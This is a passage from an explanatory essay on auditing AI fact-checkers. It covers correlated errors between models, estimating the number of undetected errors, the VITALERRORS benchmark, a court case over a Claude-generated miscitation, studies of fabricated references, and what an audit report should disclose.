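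Different models also tend to make the same errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites a comparison of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports a figure of 87% on legal questions. If two checkers have learned the same wrong date, a second check won't catch it.

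Using models from different companies helps, but doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate the number of cases of a disease from two registers. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that the hospital doctors who record a diagnosis in one register often report it to the other as well. A case in one register is therefore more likely to be in the other, which makes the estimated total too low. The review recommends using at least three sources, because two aren't enough to tell whether they depend on each other.

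The estimate can also be too high when one checker is good at numbers and the other at citations, because they will find few of the same errors even when few remain undetected. But for two similar models, it is safer to treat N as a minimum. Errors that neither model can detect, such as most deletions, add nothing to a, b or m, so the estimate leaves them out.

### The case for checking details less

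It may be sensible for a checker to neglect details, because auditors have limited time and errors in the main finding usually do more harm. In the example with ten errors, a checker that found 37% of both central and peripheral errors would find the same total, 3.7, but it would leave 1.3 central errors instead of 0.3. If a central error does 20 times as much harm as a peripheral one, the errors left by this checker would do two and a half times as much harm as those left by the checker that neglects details.

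Wanner and colleagues make a similar argument against the usual factuality scores, in which one wrong claim among twenty lowers the score by the same amount whether or not that claim is the answer to the question.

Their test, VITALERRORS (October 2025), has 6,733 questions and requests from six existing datasets. GPT-4o wrote a paragraph in reply to each. It then made two altered copies, one with the most important piece of information removed and one with it falsified. In one reply, Geronimo became a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache. The researchers compared FActScore, which is the share of all claims that trusted sources support, with the same share for vital claims only. These are the results for questions with a single answer:

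| Measure | Original | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims that sources support | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Vital claims that sources support | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Replies with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |

Falsifying the answer to the question lowered the ordinary score by only 6 points but the score for vital claims by 24. Removing the answer changed neither score, because a missing claim can't be wrong. It did lower a separate measure, the share of vital facts from the sources that the reply included, from 52% to 27%.

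This is good evidence that equal weights can hide a serious error. The strictest measure, in the last row, is less useful for detecting errors because it also flagged 45% of the unaltered replies. Some of those flags may have been correct, since GPT-4o's original replies could contain mistakes.

The test can't show how much less a peripheral error should count, because the researchers never altered a peripheral claim. They leave the weights open and suggest that they may depend on the topic and users' preferences. Scoring only the vital claims would be too extreme for an audit, because a reply could have every date wrong and still get full marks.

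It is also hard to say which claims are vital when a document doesn't answer one question, so a checker that skips details has to guess what the reader needs. GPT-4o labelled about a fifth of the claims vital for single-answer questions and two-fifths for open-ended requests such as biographies. Wanner and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether a person's birthplace matters more than their occupation.

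### The harm a wrong detail can do

A detail can be peripheral to a document and still matter greatly to the person it concerns. In February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica took down an article containing invented quotations. According to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*, an AI tool had generated the quotations, the article attributed them to someone who never said them, and the site fired the reporter.

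#### A wrong title in court

In 2025, music publishers were suing Anthropic over copyright, and the two sides disagreed about how many records of conversations with Claude the company should hand over. Anthropic's expert cited a statistics article to support a proposed margin of error. The article was real, but the citation gave the wrong title and authors, which damaged the expert's evidence.

A lawyer at the firm representing Anthropic had found the article through Google. According to the *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (Dukanovic, 2025), Dukanovic, another lawyer at the firm, gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors. The firm's staff then checked the citation by hand. They opened the article, confirmed that it supported the expert's statement, and corrected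 the volume and page numbers, but didn't notice that the title and authors were wrong.

The publishers' lawyers told the court that an article cited in an expert's written statement didn't exist. In the *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), the judge accepted that the article existed but called the citation "a plain and simple AI hallucination". The judge struck out the paragraph containing the citation and wrote that the mistake undermined the credibility of the whole statement, which was a factor in the decision.

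By the experts' formula, Anthropic's margin of 25% would have required about a million records, and the publishers' 5% about 26 million. The judge chose 11.3%, which required five million. The citation can't fully explain that choice, because the experts had agreed that any margin from 10% to 25% would be valid. The error was still peripheral, because correcting the title and authors would not have changed the expert's argument.

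This case shows that a model can introduce an error after the research is finished. It isn't evidence about models as checkers, because people missed the error. In *Bye-bye, Bluebook?*, Dahl and Martínez (2026) gave six models complete and accurate details of legal sources and asked them to format the citations. The models got between 22.7% and 51.3% exactly right. Many of the failures were harmless, because the strict scoring counted even wrong italics as an error. But small details help a reader find the source. Dahl and Martínez describe a court that couldn't find a case because the lawyers had left out its full date.

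#### References to works that don't exist

A wrong detail can also be a sign that a source is fabricated. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. It estimates that there were 146,932 references to non-existent works in 2025 across three collections of preprints and one of journal articles.

The researchers searched for each title in large databases and then on Google Scholar. Some searches fail because a real work is obscure or the software misreads its title. Such failures also happened before language models were widely used, at a rate that stayed fairly stable until late 2022. The researchers therefore treated that rate as the normal level of error and counted only the failures above it.

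Suppose that 1% of references had no match before language models came into use. At that rate, 10,000 of a million references in a later month would have no match. If the researchers find 14,000, they attribute the extra 4,000 to language models, but they can't tell which of the 14,000 those are.

The subtraction works only if the normal level would have stayed the same. If authors had begun to cite more obscure works for some other reason, the method would count those too. The researchers have evidence that language models are responsible, since the excess was larger in fields and papers with more signs of AI writing. To get the total, the researchers also assumed that the trend up to August 2025 continued for the rest of the year. On the other hand, the total leaves out citations that give a real title with the wrong authors or year.

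By August 2025, the excess was between 0.21% and 0.39% of references in three of the collections and 1.91% in SSRN, which hosts mostly social science and law. Most of the affected papers mixed a few invented references with many real ones. An auditor who checks five references out of fifty could easily miss the invented ones.

Invented references tend to come with other problems. The rate was 2.2% among manuscripts that arXiv moderators had rejected, about 4.5 times the rate among accepted ones, although the moderators don't systematically check references. This is a correlation, but it is a good reason to check a paper more closely after finding one invented source.

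Later checks often don't remove non-existent references. When Zhao and colleagues followed biology preprints to their published versions, 85.3% of these references were still there. Some invented works now have entries on Google Scholar because other papers cite them, so a checker that searches for the title may conclude that the work exists. The researchers' own method accepted a title if several papers cited it, so it would have missed widely cited fakes.

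### What an audit report should disclose

The law firm could truthfully have written "citations checked", because its staff had compared the article with the expert's statement and corrected the page numbers. But the title and authors were still wrong, and readers couldn't have known that from those words. An audit report should therefore list what the checker compared, which sources the checker opened, and how many errors of each kind the checker finds in a test.

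Here is an invented example for a document with 300 statements. The auditor estimated from a hand-checked sample that 5% of each kind were wrong, and planted 50 errors of each kind in copies of similar documents:

| Kind | Checked | Route | Planted errors found | Statements flagged | Probably still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 120 of 120 | Arithmetic and source tables | 40 of 50 | 6 | 1.2 |
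| Names and dates | 60 of 100 | Web search | 25 of 50 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Citations | 80 of 80 | The model's memory | 10 of 50 | 2 | 3.2 |

The last column assumes that the checker flags 1% of correct statements and that someone fixes every real error it flags. It uses the same formula as the 1.1% and 4.1% figures, then adds 5% of the 40 names and dates that nobody checked. About eight errors probably remain, and fewer than two of them are numbers.

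The auditor should give the counts of planted errors as well as the percentages. Catching 10 out of 50 is 20%, but with so few errors the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. The auditor should also state what kinds of error were planted, because a detection rate for invented references doesn't apply to sentences that misrepresent real papers.

The measured rates apply to one setup, so the report has to identify the model, the tools it used and its instructions, including any instruction to leave out minor problems. It should also give the date of the check. Litvak recorded the dates of all the runs because providers update some models without changing their names, and the two commercial tools had no visible version number.

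If the auditor hasn't measured a detection rate, the report should say that the rate is unknown. For the citations in this example, the report could say, "The model checked 80 citations from memory and flagged two. In a test with 50 planted citation errors, it found 10."
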